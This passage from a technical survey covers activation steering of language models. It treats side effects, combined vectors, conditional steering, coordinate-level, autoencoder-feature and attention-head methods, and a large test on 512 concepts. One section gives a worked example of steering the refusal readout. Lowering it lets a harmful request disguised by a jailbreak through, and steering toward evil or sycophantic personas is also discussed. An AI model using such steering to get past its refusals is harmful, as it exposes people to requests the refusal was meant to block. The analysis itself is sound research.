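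They also proved that a model steered hard enough, towards joy for example, responds to every prompt in the same way. Transformers rescale their activations before computing the output, so once $\alpha v$ is much larger than everything else, the rescaled result is the same whatever the user wrote.

The useful range also differs between inputs. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) offers a geometric explanation. Each input has an ideal step from what the model was about to write to a fluent text that shows the target concept. A steering vector averaged over many examples misses this step by a sideways error, which mixes the target with other concepts. The error helps if the target dominates the mixture, but delays or suppresses the target if the other concepts dominate. Gao and colleagues prove that one can estimate the size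 of the error but not whether it will help or hinder. Their proofs use an idealised space in which every point corresponds to one output, which is very different from a middle layer of a transformer, though they report the predicted pattern across 100 concepts and several models. If they are right, even a vector extracted from perfect examples will fail on some inputs, and inspecting the vector will not show why.

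### Side effects of a single vector

The sum of directions also gives the size of a side effect. Let $v$ be a steering vector and $w$ the readout of some other behaviour, both of length 1. Steering changes the readout by

$$w \cdot (h + \alpha v) - w \cdot h = \alpha\,(v \cdot w)$$

and for vectors of length 1, $v \cdot w$ is the cosine of the angle between them. With $\alpha = 8$ and a cosine of 0.3, the other behaviour shifts by 2.4. If the target's own readout points along $v$, the target shifts by 8.

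Random directions in a high-dimensional space are almost always nearly perpendicular. In $d$ dimensions their cosine has a typical size of $1/\sqrt{d}$, which for $d$ = 4,096 is 1/64, or about 0.016. The shift in an unrelated behaviour is then about 0.12, a twentieth of the shift in the related behaviour. Even among a million random readouts, the largest cosine should be only about 0.08. Side effects are therefore mainly a risk for related behaviours. An operator who raises a model's extraversion has little reason to worry about its knowledge of geography, but good reason to check whether it is still willing to disagree with people.

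Steering one feature barely changes how later layers read another if the first feature's vector is nearly perpendicular to the second's probe, the vector those layers use to read it. Researchers often report the cosine between the two steering vectors instead, which is not quite the right quantity. Suppose the steering vector for extraversion is (1, 0) and the one for formality is (0.6, 0.8), so their cosine is 0.6. If the probe for formality is (0, 1.25), adding the formality vector raises the formality reading by 1, while adding the extraversion vector doesn't change it. Garg and colleagues show that such arrangements are possible in general. So the overlap between personality vectors that Bhandari and colleagues found makes side effects likely but doesn't prove them.

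An operator who knows the readout $w$ can remove the side effect by steering with $v - (v \cdot w)\,w$ instead of $v$. When the target's readout points along $v$, the corrected vector keeps a share $1 - (v \cdot w)^2$ of the push on the target, which is 91% at a cosine of 0.3 but only 19% at 0.9. Joint control therefore requires perpendicular directions only if the operator applies each vector unchanged. With corrections, it is enough that no readout is a weighted sum of the others. This is impossible when there are more behaviours than dimensions. Gao and colleagues give the example of three independent concepts in a plane, where changing one always affects another.

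### Several vectors at once

Now suppose an operator adds $k$ vectors of length 1, each with strength $\alpha$, and every pair has cosine $\rho$. The squared length of the total push is the sum of $k$ terms equal to $\alpha^2$ and $k(k-1)$ terms equal to $\alpha^2\rho$, so

$$\left\lVert \sum_{i=1}^{k} \alpha v_i \right\rVert = \alpha\sqrt{k + k(k-1)\rho}$$

Four perpendicular steering vectors, each with a strength of 8, have a total strength of 16. If their pairwise cosines are 0.3, the total is about 22. With 20 vectors, the total is about 36 if they are perpendicular and about 93 if their cosines are 0.3. A strength that is safe for one vector can therefore be far too high for several together, and an operator who tunes each vector separately will not notice until they are combined.

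Overlap can sometimes help. If each readout points along its own steering vector, raising all four behaviours shifts each of them by 8(1 + 3 × 0.3) = 15.2, because each vector also raises the other three behaviours. Raising two and lowering the other two shifts each by only 5.6. Overlapping vectors therefore work best for combinations that the model already tends to produce and worst for unusual ones, such as an extraverted but disagreeable assistant. In practice, *Extending Activation Steering to Broad Skills and Multiple Behaviours* (2024) reports that merging several behaviours' vectors into one was largely unsuccessful.

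### The price of a stronger push

Wolf, Wies and colleagues (2024), in *Tradeoffs Between Alignment and Helpfulness in Language Models with Steering Methods*, put bounds on both the gain from steering and the loss. They score a behaviour as the probability of a desired answer minus the probability of an undesired one, so the score $B$ runs from −1 to 1. With a steering strength of $r$, they prove that

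$$B(r) \ge \tanh\left(\Delta\lambda r + \operatorname{arctanh} B_0\right)$$

where $B_0$ is the score without steering, $\Delta$ is the margin by which steering separates desired from undesired answers, and $\lambda$ converts the strength into movement at the last layer. The formula is simpler than it looks. It is equivalent to saying that steering multiplies the odds of a desired answer by at least $e^{2\Delta\lambda r}$. If a model gives the desired answer a quarter of the time and $\Delta\lambda = 1$, a strength of 1 raises this to at least 71%.

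They measure helpfulness as the probability $P$ of a correct answer to an unrelated question, and bound it from above:

$$P(r) \le \frac{P_0}{P_0 + (1-P_0)\,a\,(1-\epsilon)\left(1 + \tfrac{1}{2}(\lambda\sigma\beta r)^2\right)}$$

Here $P_0$ is the probability without steering, $\sigma$ is the amount of noise that steering adds to the scores of possible answers, $a$ and $\beta$ depend on the question, and $\epsilon$ is the probability the model gives to tokens outside its top few. When the steering strength is near zero, this bound falls with the square of the strength, while the bound on the target rises in proportion to it, so weak steering should gain more than it loses.

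Both results depend on strong assumptions. The first requires the change at the last layer to separate desired answers from undesired ones for the given query, which is close to assuming that the steering vector works. It also treats the movement at the last layer as proportional to $r$, which can't hold indefinitely because of the rescaling that Taimeskhanov and colleagues analysed. So even if enough steering can guarantee a desired answer to any prompt, as Wolf and colleagues conclude, that answer may well no longer relate to the prompt. The second result assumes that steering pushes correct and incorrect answers at random on an unrelated question. That is reasonable when cosines are around 0.016, but it doesn't cover related behaviours, where the shifts are largest and all go in the same direction.

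The second bound is also loose. Wolf and colleagues found values of $a$ no higher than 0.5. With $a$ = 0.5, $\epsilon$ = 0.1 and $\lambda\sigma\beta$ = 0.5, a model that starts at 80% has a bound of 90% before any steering. The bound drops below 80% only when $r$ passes about 3.1, so up to that point the theorem is compatible with no loss.

The experiments give better support for the shape of the curve. On Llama 2 13B and its chat version, a strength of 2.5 was enough to turn the behaviour score from negative to positive for every behaviour tested, and the probability of correct answers on MMLU declined roughly as a parabola. However, the researchers fitted the constants to the curves, getting values of $\Delta\lambda$ from 0.5 to 3, while separate measurements gave 0.1 to 0.4. A faster rise than predicted doesn't violate a lower bound, but it means one can't use the measured constants to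 choose a strength.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues derived a quadratic loss in another way. A perfectly trained model predicts its training text as well as it can, so any small change makes its predictions worse. Because the prediction error is smooth and at its minimum, it increases in proportion to $\alpha^2$ for small $\alpha$. They observed the resulting U-shaped curve in all the models they tested, on a million tokens of web text. The curve describes average performance, so a particular exam score can still rise slightly. If the loss depends only on the length of the push, the overlap between the four vectors above nearly doubles it, since $22^2/16^2$ is about 1.9.

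### What a constant vector can't do

The shift $\alpha(v \cdot w)$ doesn't depend on $h$, so under a linear readout, a constant vector changes a behaviour by the same amount on every input. It therefore can't raise the behaviour on some inputs while lowering it on others, or change how the inputs rank on that behaviour.

Suppose a model refuses whenever its refusal readout is above zero, and the readout is 2 for a plainly harmful request, 1 for a harmless question about a prop knife, and 0.5 for a harmful request disguised by a jailbreak. The model refuses all three. Lowering every readout by 1.5 gives 0.5, −0.5 and −1, so the model now answers the prop knife question, as the operator wanted, but also complies with the disguised request. No value of $\alpha$ can make it answer the question and still refuse the disguised request, because steering shifts both readouts equally and the harmless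 question has the higher one. Goyal and Daumé found that steering against over-refusal passes ordinary tests but fails under jailbreaks, which is what we would expect if real models behave like this.

Real models aren't linear from the steered layer to the output, so a constant vector can have opposite effects on different inputs. But the operator can't choose which inputs get which effect, and Gao and colleagues' account suggests that even predicting this would be hard.

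### Conditional steering

The strength has to depend on the input to get round this limit. The simplest way is a gate that switches on a fixed vector when the activations meet some condition. A gate can steer the question about the prop knife without steering the disguised request if only the question meets the condition. It can't push the two in opposite directions unless the strength can also change sign.

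Hsu, Beaglehole and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models*, allow it to. They calculate the strength from the activations using a second vector $c$, which they call a sensing vector, and a constant $c_0$:

$$h' = h + (c \cdot h + c_0)\,v$$

The shift in a readout $w$ is now $(c \cdot h + c_0)(v \cdot w)$, which can be positive for one input and negative for another. It can also change sign within a single reply. In one example, the method makes one field of a structured answer more positive and another more negative. The added vector always points along $v$, so the operator can choose when each side effect occurs but not its size relative to the effect on the target. The method also can't move every day of the week forward by one, because that would take at least two directions with separate strengths.

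Rearranging the formula gives $h' = (I + v c^{\top})h + c_0 v$, where $I$ is the identity matrix. This is a rank-one change to a linear map, the same form as the smallest adapters used in fine-tuning, which train both vectors. Hsu and colleagues fix $v$ in advance and train only $c$ and $c_0$, by next-token prediction on examples of the desired output. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers of 4,096 numbers, so they train about 131,000 values, whereas ordinary steering tunes only a single strength. They also found that on several tasks a random direction could steer the model once they had trained $c$ and $c_0$. In those cases most of the control must come from the trained values, so success is weak evidence that the behaviour has a direction of its own.

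## Experiments that steer smaller parts of the network

Adding a steering vector usually changes every number in the residual stream at one layer, including many that have little to do with the target behaviour. Several groups have tried changing less, hoping to control more kinds of behaviour or cause fewer side effects. Some change only selected coordinates of the activations, some only selected features of a sparse autoencoder, and some only selected attention heads, which are the parts of each layer that move information between tokens.

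### At most a hundred coordinates

AUSteer, the method of Feng and colleagues, starts from a fact about matrix multiplication. A transformer spends much of its time multiplying a vector of activations $x$ by a matrix of weights $W$. The product is a sum of the matrix's columns, each multiplied by one activation:

$$y = Wx = \sum_i x_i W_{:,i}$$

Changing $x_i$ therefore changes only how much of column $i$ goes into the result. Feng and colleagues call each column an atomic unit. They count 131,072 of them in Llama 2 7B Chat, 4,096 in each of 32 layers.

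They argue that these units do such different jobs that steering them all together is wasteful. To show this, they steered a single attention head of the Llama model on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. The unsteered model answered 70.5% correctly. Steering all 128 of the head's coordinates with SADI, an earlier method that rescales the activations of selected heads, raised accuracy to 73.7%. Steering coordinate 84 alone raised it to 74.5%, while steering some other coordinates reduced accuracy.

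This comparison is biased towards coordinate 84, which was the best of the 32 they sampled. In their example, steering it makes "yes" more likely and "no" less likely. Steering it might therefore help by correcting a model that answers "no" too often, without improving its grasp of the questions. More fundamentally, if one rotated the axes of the activation space, the product would still be a sum of columns, and each new column would still favour its own set of words. So the coordinates' different effects are not evidence that single coordinates are the natural units to steer.

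To decide which coordinates to steer, the experimenter compares contrastive pairs, in which the same question appears once with a correct answer and once with an incorrect one. For each pair $j$, Feng and colleagues take the value of coordinate $i$ with the correct answer, subtract its value with the incorrect one, and call the result the coordinate's "activation momentum":

$$m_{ij} = x_{ij}^{+} - x_{ij}^{-}$$

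Let $r_i^{+}$ be the share of pairs in which this is positive and $r_i^{-}$ the share in which it is negative. The coordinate's score is the larger of the two. Only the sign of each difference counts, because activations tend to grow from layer to layer, so a score based on size would favour late layers. The experimenter ranks all the coordinates in the network, keeps the top $k$, with $k$ no more than 100, and replaces each with

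$$\hat x_i = x_i + \gamma_i x_i, \qquad \gamma_i = \begin{cases} \alpha\, r_i^{+} & \text{if } r_i^{+} > r_i^{-} \\ -\alpha\, r_i^{-} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $\alpha$ is an overall strength. Suppose a coordinate takes the values 3, 5, 2 and 4 with correct answers and 1, 2, 4 and 1 with incorrect ones. It is higher for the correct answer in three pairs out of four, so $r_i^{+}$ = 0.75. With $\alpha$ = 2, $\gamma_i$ is 1.5, and a value of 2 becomes 5.

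The update can also push the wrong way. Suppose another coordinate is always −1 with correct answers and −3 with incorrect ones. It is always higher for the correct answer, so $\gamma_i$ is 2, and a value of −2 becomes −6, which is further from −1. The rule moves a coordinate towards the correct answers only when its value is positive. Feng and colleagues also say that scaling preserves the sign of the activation, but this fails for coordinates that are usually lower with correct answers. The best values of $\alpha$ they found were between 8 and 100, and with $\alpha$ = 8 and $r_i^{-}$ = 0.75, the rule multiplies the coordinate by 1 − 6 = −5. AUSteer may still work, but probably not entirely for the reasons Feng and colleagues give.

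### What AUSteer achieved

Feng and colleagues tested AUSteer on seven tasks. Three require common sense (BoolQ, COPA and WinoGrande) and two consist of arithmetic word problems (SVAMP and MAWPS). The other two are open-ended writing tasks, in which the model must either continue a provocative prompt without toxic language or write replies that people prefer. They used 700 to 1,000 contrastive pairs per task. One version of AUSteer changes coordinates in the attention heads, and the other changes coordinates in the feed-forward blocks, the parts of each layer that process each token separately.

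The results on Gemma-2-9B, averaged over the five tasks with right and wrong answers, include several tests in which the researchers replaced one part of the feed-forward version:

| Method | Coordinates changed | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0 | 78.21% |
| Contrastive activation addition | 3,584 | 81.11% |
| SADI | 256 per selected head | 82.05% |
| AUSteer, attention heads | up to 100 | 82.83% |
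| AUSteer, feed-forward blocks | up to 100 | 83.96% |
| Same, with random coordinates | up to 100 | 79.08% |
| Same, with a fixed vector instead of scaling | up to 100 | 82.05% |
| Same, with one strength for every coordinate | up to 100 | 83.04% |
| Same, with coordinates chosen by size of difference | up to 100 | 83.12% |

Most of the average gain came from one task, COPA, in which the model picks the more plausible cause or effect of an event. Accuracy on COPA rose from 77.4% to 97.6%, which accounts for 70% of the average improvement over the unsteered model and more than half of the lead over SADI. On BoolQ the improvement was 0.6 points. On SVAMP, AUSteer's feed-forward version beat SADI by two points, or six questions out of 300.

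AUSteer also did best on average on the other two main models. It raised Llama 2 7B Chat from 56.0% to 61.3%, against 59.5% for SADI, and Qwen3-8B from 78.6% to 83.2%, against 80.8%. On Qwen, however, the attention-head version did better. On Llama 3.3 70B, compressed to four bits per weight, AUSteer gained 0.6 to 1.8 points on the three commonsense tasks.

Results on open-ended text are similar. A language model compared Gemma's steered and unsteered replies to 200 prompts and chose the steered ones more often, by a margin of 30 percentage points with AUSteer and 25.5 with SADI. On toxicity, every steering method scored above 98.7% on Gemma, which left little room for improvement.

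### Why fewer coordinates can help

Adding fixed amounts to a few coordinates is the same as adding a vector whose other entries are all zero. A method that can add any vector at that point could add this one too, so limiting the change to a few coordinates doesn't allow anything new. AUSteer's advantage must come from which coordinates it changes and from scaling the change with the input.

The replacement tests give a rough estimate of how much each part of AUSteer contributes. The full method gained 5.75 points over the unsteered model. With random coordinates, it gained only 0.87, so selection is essential. With the chosen coordinates but a fixed vector, it gained 3.84, about two thirds of the total, and scaling added the other 1.91. The counting rule matters less, since choosing coordinates by the size of the difference, as SADI does, reduced the gain by only 0.84 points.

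AUSteer is a form of conditional steering because it scales its pushes. Hsu and colleagues vary the strength of one vector according to the input, while AUSteer applies up to 100 pushes, each of which depends on the current value of its own coordinate. AUSteer has only two settings to tune, $\alpha$ and $k$.

Feng and colleagues conclude more broadly that changing many coordinates does harm. On COPA with the Llama model, accuracy was 82.8% with fewer than 100 coordinates, 73.2% with 500 and 70.8% with 1,000, which was also the accuracy without steering. But contrastive activation addition reached 75.2% on the same test while changing all 4,096 numbers at its layer. Adding a vector to thousands of activations can therefore still improve accuracy, even though multiplying thousands of them by large factors evidently fails.

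Changing only a few coordinates isn't necessarily a small change either. For one of the three main models, the best setting on WinoGrande was two coordinates with $\alpha$ = 100, which multiplies each by roughly 50 or more. The length of a step is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so moving one coordinate from 1 to 50 is as long a step as moving 2,401 coordinates by 1 each ($49^2 = 2{,}401$).

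### Different coordinates for every task

AUSteer supports a general procedure, at least for answering questions, because one recipe improved results on all five tasks for all three main models. It doesn't support general settings, since the best number of coordinates ranged from 2 to 100 across tasks and models, and the best $\alpha$ from 8 to 100. But tuning needs little data. When Feng and colleagues chose the settings for Llama using only 100 validation examples per search, average accuracy was 61.0%, compared with 61.3% after a full search. Within a task, a range of neighbouring settings gave nearly the same accuracy.

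The tasks also shared very few of the chosen coordinates on Gemma-2-9B, which Feng and colleagues take as a sign that different units serve different functions. This would help with joint control if the functions were broad, such as arithmetic. But SVAMP and MAWPS both consist of arithmetic word problems, so one would expect a unit for arithmetic to be chosen for both. The prompt for one asks for a bare number and the prompt for the other asks for step-by-step working, so the coordinates may have more to do with the format of the answer than with the skill.

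We also can't tell whether AUSteer has fewer side effects. Feng and colleagues tested each intervention only on the task they had chosen it for, and did not check whether steering for COPA made the model worse at arithmetic or changed how it refused requests. By "less intrusive" they mean that fewer numbers change. The closest they came to checking for side effects was having three people rate the fluency and variety of the steered text. On Gemma, the raters gave AUSteer 4.3 out of 5, SADI 4.2 and a method based on sparse autoencoders 4.4. Feng and colleagues compared AUSteer only with other steering methods, so we don't know whether a better prompt would have done as well. They also steered towards correct or preferable answers, which are quite unlike a trait that an operator may want to raise for one user and lower for another.

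### Steering a single autoencoder feature

Sparse autoencoders offer another way to make an intervention small. Instead of working with the model's own coordinates, the experimenter first looks for a better set of directions. The autoencoder turns an activation vector $x$ into a much longer list of feature values $z$, most of them zero, and then rebuilds $x$ from that list:

$$z = \sigma(xW_{\text{enc}} + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat x = zW_{\text{dec}} + b_{\text{dec}}$$

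In Gemma Scope, a public collection of autoencoders for the Gemma 2 models, $\sigma$ sets a value to zero unless it exceeds a threshold learned for that feature. Training minimises

$$\lVert x - \hat x \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_0$$

where $\lVert z \rVert_0$ is the number of nonzero features, so the autoencoder has to rebuild $x$ accurately while using few features at a time. Some of the Gemma Scope autoencoders have about 131,000 features, of which only ten or eleven are active on average. Nobody tells the autoencoder which concepts to look for. Researchers usually have a language model label the features afterwards, by reading texts on which each one is active.

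In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen steer by "clamping" a feature. They set the value of feature $f$ to a chosen number $\alpha$, rebuild the activations, and add back the part of $x$ that the autoencoder had failed to reproduce. Everything except the feature cancels, which leaves

$$x' = x + (\alpha - z_f)\,d_f$$

where $d_f$ is the row of $W_{\text{dec}}$ that belongs to the feature. Clamping is therefore another way of adding a vector. Its strength adjusts to the input, because the push is weaker if the feature is already active. The intervention involves one feature out of 131,000, but $d_f$ generally has no zero entries, so it changes every coordinate of the residual stream.

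An autoencoder can also be used to clean up an ordinary steering vector. Steering Target Atoms, the method in *Beyond Prompt Engineering* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025), does roughly this. It uses an autoencoder to find the features, or "atoms", that matter for a behaviour and builds an intervention on the residual stream from them. When Feng and colleagues tested it on Gemma-2-9B, it averaged 81.86% on their five tasks. Contrastive activation addition, which also acts on the residual stream and used the same contrastive pairs, averaged 81.11%, so the autoencoder added about three quarters of a point. Steering Target Atoms also needs a suitable autoencoder, which existed for only a few families of models.

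Wang and colleagues claim that steering controls a model better than prompting does, particularly on safety. But they turned the prompts into steering vectors for the comparison, so it shows only whether the same content works better as a vector than as text. A better prompt might still give a better result than steering.

### What AxBench found

*AxBench*, the benchmark of 500 concepts by Wu and colleagues, provides the broadest comparison of autoencoder features with other methods. They took the concepts from the labels of the features themselves, which should have given the features an advantage. The methods that needed examples had 144 per concept. The scores below run from 0 to 2, and the last column averages over two layers in each of two models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B:

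| Method | Gemma-2-9B, layer 20 | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 1.075 | 0.894 |
| Fine-tuning with small adapters (LoRA) | 0.602 | 0.615 |
| Vector trained to detect and produce the concept | 0.630 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.322 | 0.239 |
| Autoencoder feature, chosen by its label | 0.191 | 0.165 |
| Autoencoder feature, chosen by detection | 0.186 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.108 | 0.098 |

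Prompting scored better than the labelled feature on about 94% of concepts, counting ties as half, and the difference in means scored better than the feature on 59%. Training the autoencoder took far more computation than calculating a difference in means, which only requires averaging over examples.

To avoid relying on poor labels, Wu and colleagues also tried picking whichever feature best separated the 144 examples. This raised the average detection score from 0.70 to 0.92, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, but made steering slightly worse. The linear probe was a more extreme case. It detected concepts almost as well as any method, at 0.94, but steered worse than nearly all of them. A direction that reliably shows when a concept is present in the text can thus be nearly useless for adding that concept.

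### Choosing features by what they do

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) replied in *SAEs Are Good for Steering* that AxBench had picked the wrong features. They gave each feature an input score, for how well it captures the kind of text that activates the feature, and an output score, for how well it captures the feature's effect on what the model writes. In Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, most features scored high on one and low on the other. Labels are usually based on the text that activates a feature, so choosing a feature by its label often yields one that responds to a concept but does little to produce it.

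When Arad and colleagues kept only features with high output scores, steering with those features outperformed every other steering method at layer 31 of Gemma-2-9B. At layer 20, it reached 90.7% of the best method's score. That method may have been the trained vector, which scored 0.63 at that layer in tests by Wu and colleagues. If so, the features scored about 0.57, which is about half the score for prompting.

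Jørgensen and Hansen thought the labels were at fault, so they replaced them. They ran Gemma-2-9B on posts from eleven Stack Exchange forums, where users tag each question with its topics, and looked for features that were active on posts with a given tag and rarely on others. For each forum, they kept the 50 best matches between a feature and a tag. On several forums, steering with these features scored about as well as LoRA had in *AxBench*. Prompting still did better, partly because its scores rose too. They may have risen because a tag such as "baseball" is easier to follow than the original descriptions.

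They also used an output score to screen features, but found that leaving it out made only a modest difference. This is hard to reconcile with the account of Arad and colleagues, in which the output score matters most. The results may differ because broad, common topics have features that both detect and produce them, while the narrower concepts in *AxBench* often don't. Jørgensen and Hansen required each tag to appear on at least 50 posts, and suggest that this favoured topics common enough for the autoencoder to have learned.

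Jørgensen and Hansen began with the features and kept the concepts that matched them best. An operator who wants general control starts with a behaviour and needs a feature for it, which the autoencoder may not have. Their result is therefore good evidence that many features steer well, but it provides little evidence about what share of behaviours one could steer this way. They are modest about the practical uses, calling feature steering "an exercise in *controlled* damage" and recommending it mainly for research.

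A single feature may also be too small a unit to steer with, because autoencoders often split one concept into several narrower features, each active on only some of the relevant texts. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports, for several methods and tasks, that choosing the features with the highest statistical scores did not give the best steering. Features that pointed in nearly the same direction as a probe for the concept tended to steer about equally well, so adding the other narrower features to the intervention may help.

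### Three attention heads for six personas

Work on personas provides better evidence that a smaller intervention can have fewer side effects. In *Steering at the Source*, Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) tried to prevent the loss of coherence that comes with strong steering. The residual stream collects the output of every earlier layer, so they suspected that a vector taken from it carries much besides the persona. They therefore looked for where the persona enters the stream.

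The experiments tested six personas in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct: evil, sycophantic, hallucinating, humorous, passionate and "loser" (helpless and defeated). Each persona's vector was the difference in mean activations between prompts that ask for the persona and neutral prompts, measured at the input and output of every attention and feed-forward block. In the residual stream, the vector's direction changed gradually through the early layers, turned sharply when one attention block (in layer 20 of Qwen and layer 14 of Llama) added its output, and then stayed nearly constant. Steering the outputs of single blocks confirmed that these two had by far the largest effect, except for hallucination in Qwen, which depended on layer 19.

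They then divided the block's output among its heads. The output is the sum of what the heads write, so the difference in means, $a$, is also a sum of one part $a_i$ per head. Izawa and colleagues score each head by

$$s_i = a_i \cdot a$$

These scores add up to $a \cdot a$, the squared length of the whole vector, so each can be read as the head's share of the persona direction. Within each model, the same three heads scored much higher than the rest for every persona. Izawa and colleagues call them Style Modulation Heads. Steering only these heads increased the target traits and damaged coherence less than steering the residual stream did at the same level of the trait.

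This is encouraging for general settings, because a single location worked for several behaviours, whereas Feng and colleagues found nearly separate coordinates for each task. It is less encouraging for controlling several behaviours at once. If evil and humour pass through the same three heads, an operator can't separate them by choosing where to steer, and would need directions within those heads that don't interfere with each other. Better coherence doesn't show that such directions exist, because a model can write coherent text in which the wrong trait has changed.

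Izawa and colleagues also found that common tests can miss serious damage. Scores on MMLU's exam questions changed by less than half a percent for every persona except hallucination, even at steering strengths that made the text incoherent. Perplexity, a measure of how predictable the text is to the unsteered model, didn't reliably detect the incoherence, and an instruction-following test detected it late. The judge model's coherence ratings detected it much earlier. A stable exam score is therefore weak evidence that steering has done no harm, including for the personality vectors of Bhandari and colleagues.

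### Precise edits that change every number

An intervention can also be very precise without being small. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, edited a model's activations so that it answered as if its input had been different. Their analysis method, DISCOVER, treats an input as a set of "fillers" in "roles". In "The spy helped the poet", for example, "spy" fills the role of subject and "poet" the role of object. Each filler has a vector $f_i$ and each role a vector $r_i$, and the method approximates the activations by

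$$h \approx W\left(\sum_i f_i \otimes r_i\right) + b$$

The symbol $\otimes$ means multiplying every entry of one vector by every entry of the other, which gives a table of numbers. This preserves which word has which role. A plain sum of word vectors would lose that information, because "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" would have the same sum.

McCoy and colleagues trained the vectors, $W$ and $b$ to reproduce the activations of GPT-OSS-20b, an open model from OpenAI, on six tasks: arithmetic, logical syllogisms, predicting the output of short programs, and three kinds of grammatical transformation. They fitted a separate approximation for each task and layer. Replacing the model's own activations for the input with these approximations changed the model's accuracy by at most 2.4 percentage points on any task.

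To replace one filler with another, they subtract the old pair and add the new one:

$$h' = h + W\left((f_{\text{new}} - f_{\text{old}}) \otimes r\right)$$

This method still adds a vector, but the vector depends on the input. Such a method could in principle turn Monday into Tuesday and Thursday into Friday, which no constant vector can do, because the method would subtract whichever day was there. It changes every number in the activation vector, often at many tokens and in many layers.

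Across 31 kinds of edit, the model gave the intended answer in 90.3% of cases on average. One arithmetic edit changed the 3 to an 8 in −2 + 3 × −4, which should change the answer from −14 to −34. Edits of this kind worked 97.8% of the time. Moving an adjective from the object of a sentence to its subject worked in 98.0% of cases, and moving a prepositional phrase in 89.2%. Some failures may have been the model's ordinary mistakes, since it solved only 76% of the syllogisms without any edit.

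These success rates are much higher than steering usually achieves, but the task is also much easier to define. Each edit has one correct result, which typing the changed input would also produce. The experimenter has to specify the roles in advance, and analysing this one model took more than 3,000 hours of computing on high-end graphics processors. For a behaviour such as agreeableness, which affects a whole reply and comes in degrees, it isn't clear what the fillers and roles would be. The edits are strong evidence of how the model represents structure, which is what McCoy and colleagues wanted to find out.

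They also tested a smaller edit that changed only the activations of the word concerned, not its traces at later tokens. This worked almost as well as the larger edit for replacing a word or number, but much less well for moving one to a different role, apparently because the model spreads information about structure across many tokens.

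## One method applied to hundreds of concepts

The strongest evidence that one method can control many behaviours comes from a large intervention, which adds a vector to every token at nearly every layer. Daniel Beaglehole, Adityanarayanan Radhakrishnan and two colleagues described the method in *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models*, which appeared in *Science* in February 2026. They could find and steer more than 500 concepts, from a fear of buttons to the persona of Ada Lovelace, according to MIT News' *Exposing biases, moods, personalities, and abstract concepts hidden in large language models*. Each concept took less than a minute on one graphics processor and fewer than 500 training examples, according to UC San Diego's *A New Method to Steer AI Output Uncovers Vulnerabilities and Potential Improvements*.

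### How the method finds a direction

Like a difference in means, the method starts from two sets of prompts. *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning* (Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan, 2026) reuses the original training data and describes how the method works. Each of the 400 prompts is a request for the model's thoughts on a general statement, such as "Truth is objective". Half of the prompts begin with an instruction that brings out the concept, for example to personify someone who is afraid of marriage. At every layer, the experimenter records the activations of one token near the end of each prompt and labels them 1 if the prompt contained the instruction and 0 if it didn't.

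At each layer, an algorithm called a Recursive Feature Machine then learns to predict the label from the activations. It uses kernel regression, which bases its prediction for a new example $x$ on how similar $x$ is to each training example $x_i$:

$$\hat f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} b_i\, e^{-D_i/L}, \qquad D_i^2 = (x_i - x)^{\top} M\, (x_i - x)$$

Fitting the regression means choosing the weights $b_i$ so that the predictions come close to the labels, with a penalty to limit overfitting. $D_i$ is the distance between $x$ and the training example $x_i$. The constant $L$ controls how quickly similarity falls with distance, and the matrix $M$ controls which differences count towards the distance. $M$ starts as the identity matrix, so every coordinate counts equally at first.

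The next step measures which directions the predictions depend on. The gradient $\nabla \hat f(x_i)$ points the way in which the prediction rises fastest at example $i$. Multiplying each gradient by its own transpose and averaging gives a matrix called the average gradient outer product:

$$M_{\text{new}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla \hat f(x_i)\, \nabla \hat f(x_i)^{\top}$$

The algorithm replaces $M$ with this matrix and runs the regression again, which gives more weight to differences along directions that affected the predictions. After several rounds, it uses the top eigenvector of the last matrix as the steering vector for that layer. This is the direction along which the squared slope of the prediction is largest on average.

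If the prediction were $3x_1 + 4x_2$, the gradient would be (3, 4) everywhere and the top eigenvector would be (0.6, 0.8), the same direction that linear regression gives. The two methods differ when the prediction isn't linear. Suppose the gradient is (1, 0) at one example and (−1, 0) at another. The average gradient is zero, but the average outer product still has (1, 0) as its top eigenvector, so the method can find a direction that affects the prediction even if the effect reverses between examples. An eigenvector's sign is arbitrary, so the experimenter chooses the sign that correlates positively with the labels. If the effect reverses between examples, neither sign will steer every input in the intended direction.

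The experimenter scales each layer's steering vector to a length of 1, multiplies it by a strength that is the same for all layers, and adds it to the residual stream at every token. In Llama-3.1-8B this covers layers 2 to 32. The original strengths range from 0.55 to 0.8 per layer, but the additions accumulate in the residual stream. If the vectors all pointed the same way and the layers did nothing to counteract them, 31 additions of 0.55 would total about 17.

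### The test on 512 concepts

A language model generated the 512 concepts, in five classes of roughly 100 each: fears, moods, personas, experts in academic fields, and people who love a particular place ("topophiles"). The steered model answered five questions for each concept, and GPT-4o judged whether each answer showed the concept. When steered towards a love of Cairo, for example, Llama-3.1-8B wrote that the last time it felt completely at peace was by the Nile.

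This is a generous test. Davarmanesh and colleagues, who followed the original scoring procedure, tried between six and ten strengths on each model and kept the best result for each question, so the strength could vary between questions as well as between concepts. If each strength had an independent 20% chance of success, at least one of six would succeed 74% of the time, and at least one of ten 89%. Results for the same question are far from independent, so the real inflation is smaller, but the score still reflects what someone could achieve by reading several answers and picking the best.

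The questions also make steering easier. One asks what the scariest thing in the world is, so the model will name a fear even without steering, and the vector only has to influence which fear it names. Xu and colleagues reworded their questions to avoid this problem. The published examples also ask for answers of 20 words or less, which gives a steered model little room to return to its usual style or become incoherent.

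The test doesn't measure side effects. GPT-4o didn't rate fluency, although Davarmanesh and colleagues chose each range of steering strengths so that the highest would produce incomplete or incoherent text. The score also didn't cover how steering affected the model's other abilities.

### How much depends on one token

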